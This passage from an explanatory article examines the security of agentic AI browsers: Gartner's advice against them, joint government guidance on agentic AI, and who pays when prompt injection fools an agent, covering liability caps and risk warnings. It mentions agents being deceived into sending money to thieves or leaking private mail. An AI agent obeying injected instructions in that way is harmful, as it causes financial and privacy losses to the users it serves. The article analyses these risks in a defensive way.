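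Injection was only one of the reasons for Gartner's advice. Gartner also worried that agents would book the wrong flights, that company data would end up on AI providers' servers, and that employees would have the browser complete their security training for them. These concerns would remain even if vendors could fully prevent injection, so the advice doesn't show whether they can. Gartner also objected to default settings that put convenience before security, but vendors can change those.

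Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies". He recommends that companies assess the particular AI services behind each browser. That advice makes sense only if some products are much safer than others, as the Washington tests suggest.

On May 1, 2026, six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these countries specifically on agentic AI. It covers agents in general, not browsers specifically. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, it includes the risks of connecting agents to other systems and good practice for securing them. As the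 title suggests, the agencies expect organisations to adopt agents. An organisation can restrict what its agents access more easily than most people can at home.

Gartner and the Washington researchers gave their advice before Anthropic published the near-zero attack rates of summer 2026. Those results weaken the case for avoiding every product, but they don't provide the guarantees that Roesner and Kohlbrenner wanted. Meanwhile, vendors have given some agents more access.

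### Who pays for a deceived agent

The third standard counts compensation, but vendors are unlikely to pay users much. Guardio predicts that when someone fools the agent, "you foot the bill". OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, which applied outside most of Europe, limited the company's liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. A customer who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI, even if the agent had sent $5,000 to a thief, and would first have to establish that OpenAI was liable. Those terms predate Atlas, and local law may override such limits.

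Warnings also shift responsibility towards the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner quote one from Claude for Chrome that labels a setting "HIGH RISK" and says it "could put your data at risk". The warning is honest and lets people decline. But users can't judge from the label how likely an attack is, while the vendor has test results and records of attempted attacks.

A vendor has less reason to limit an agent's powers when its customers bear the losses than when it pays for the damage itself. Reimbursing stolen money up to a published amount would give the vendor more reason to limit those powers, and would show how small it believes the risk to be. Reimbursement would do little for someone whose private mail had leaked, so for that kind of harm, meeting the third standard depends almost entirely on prevention.
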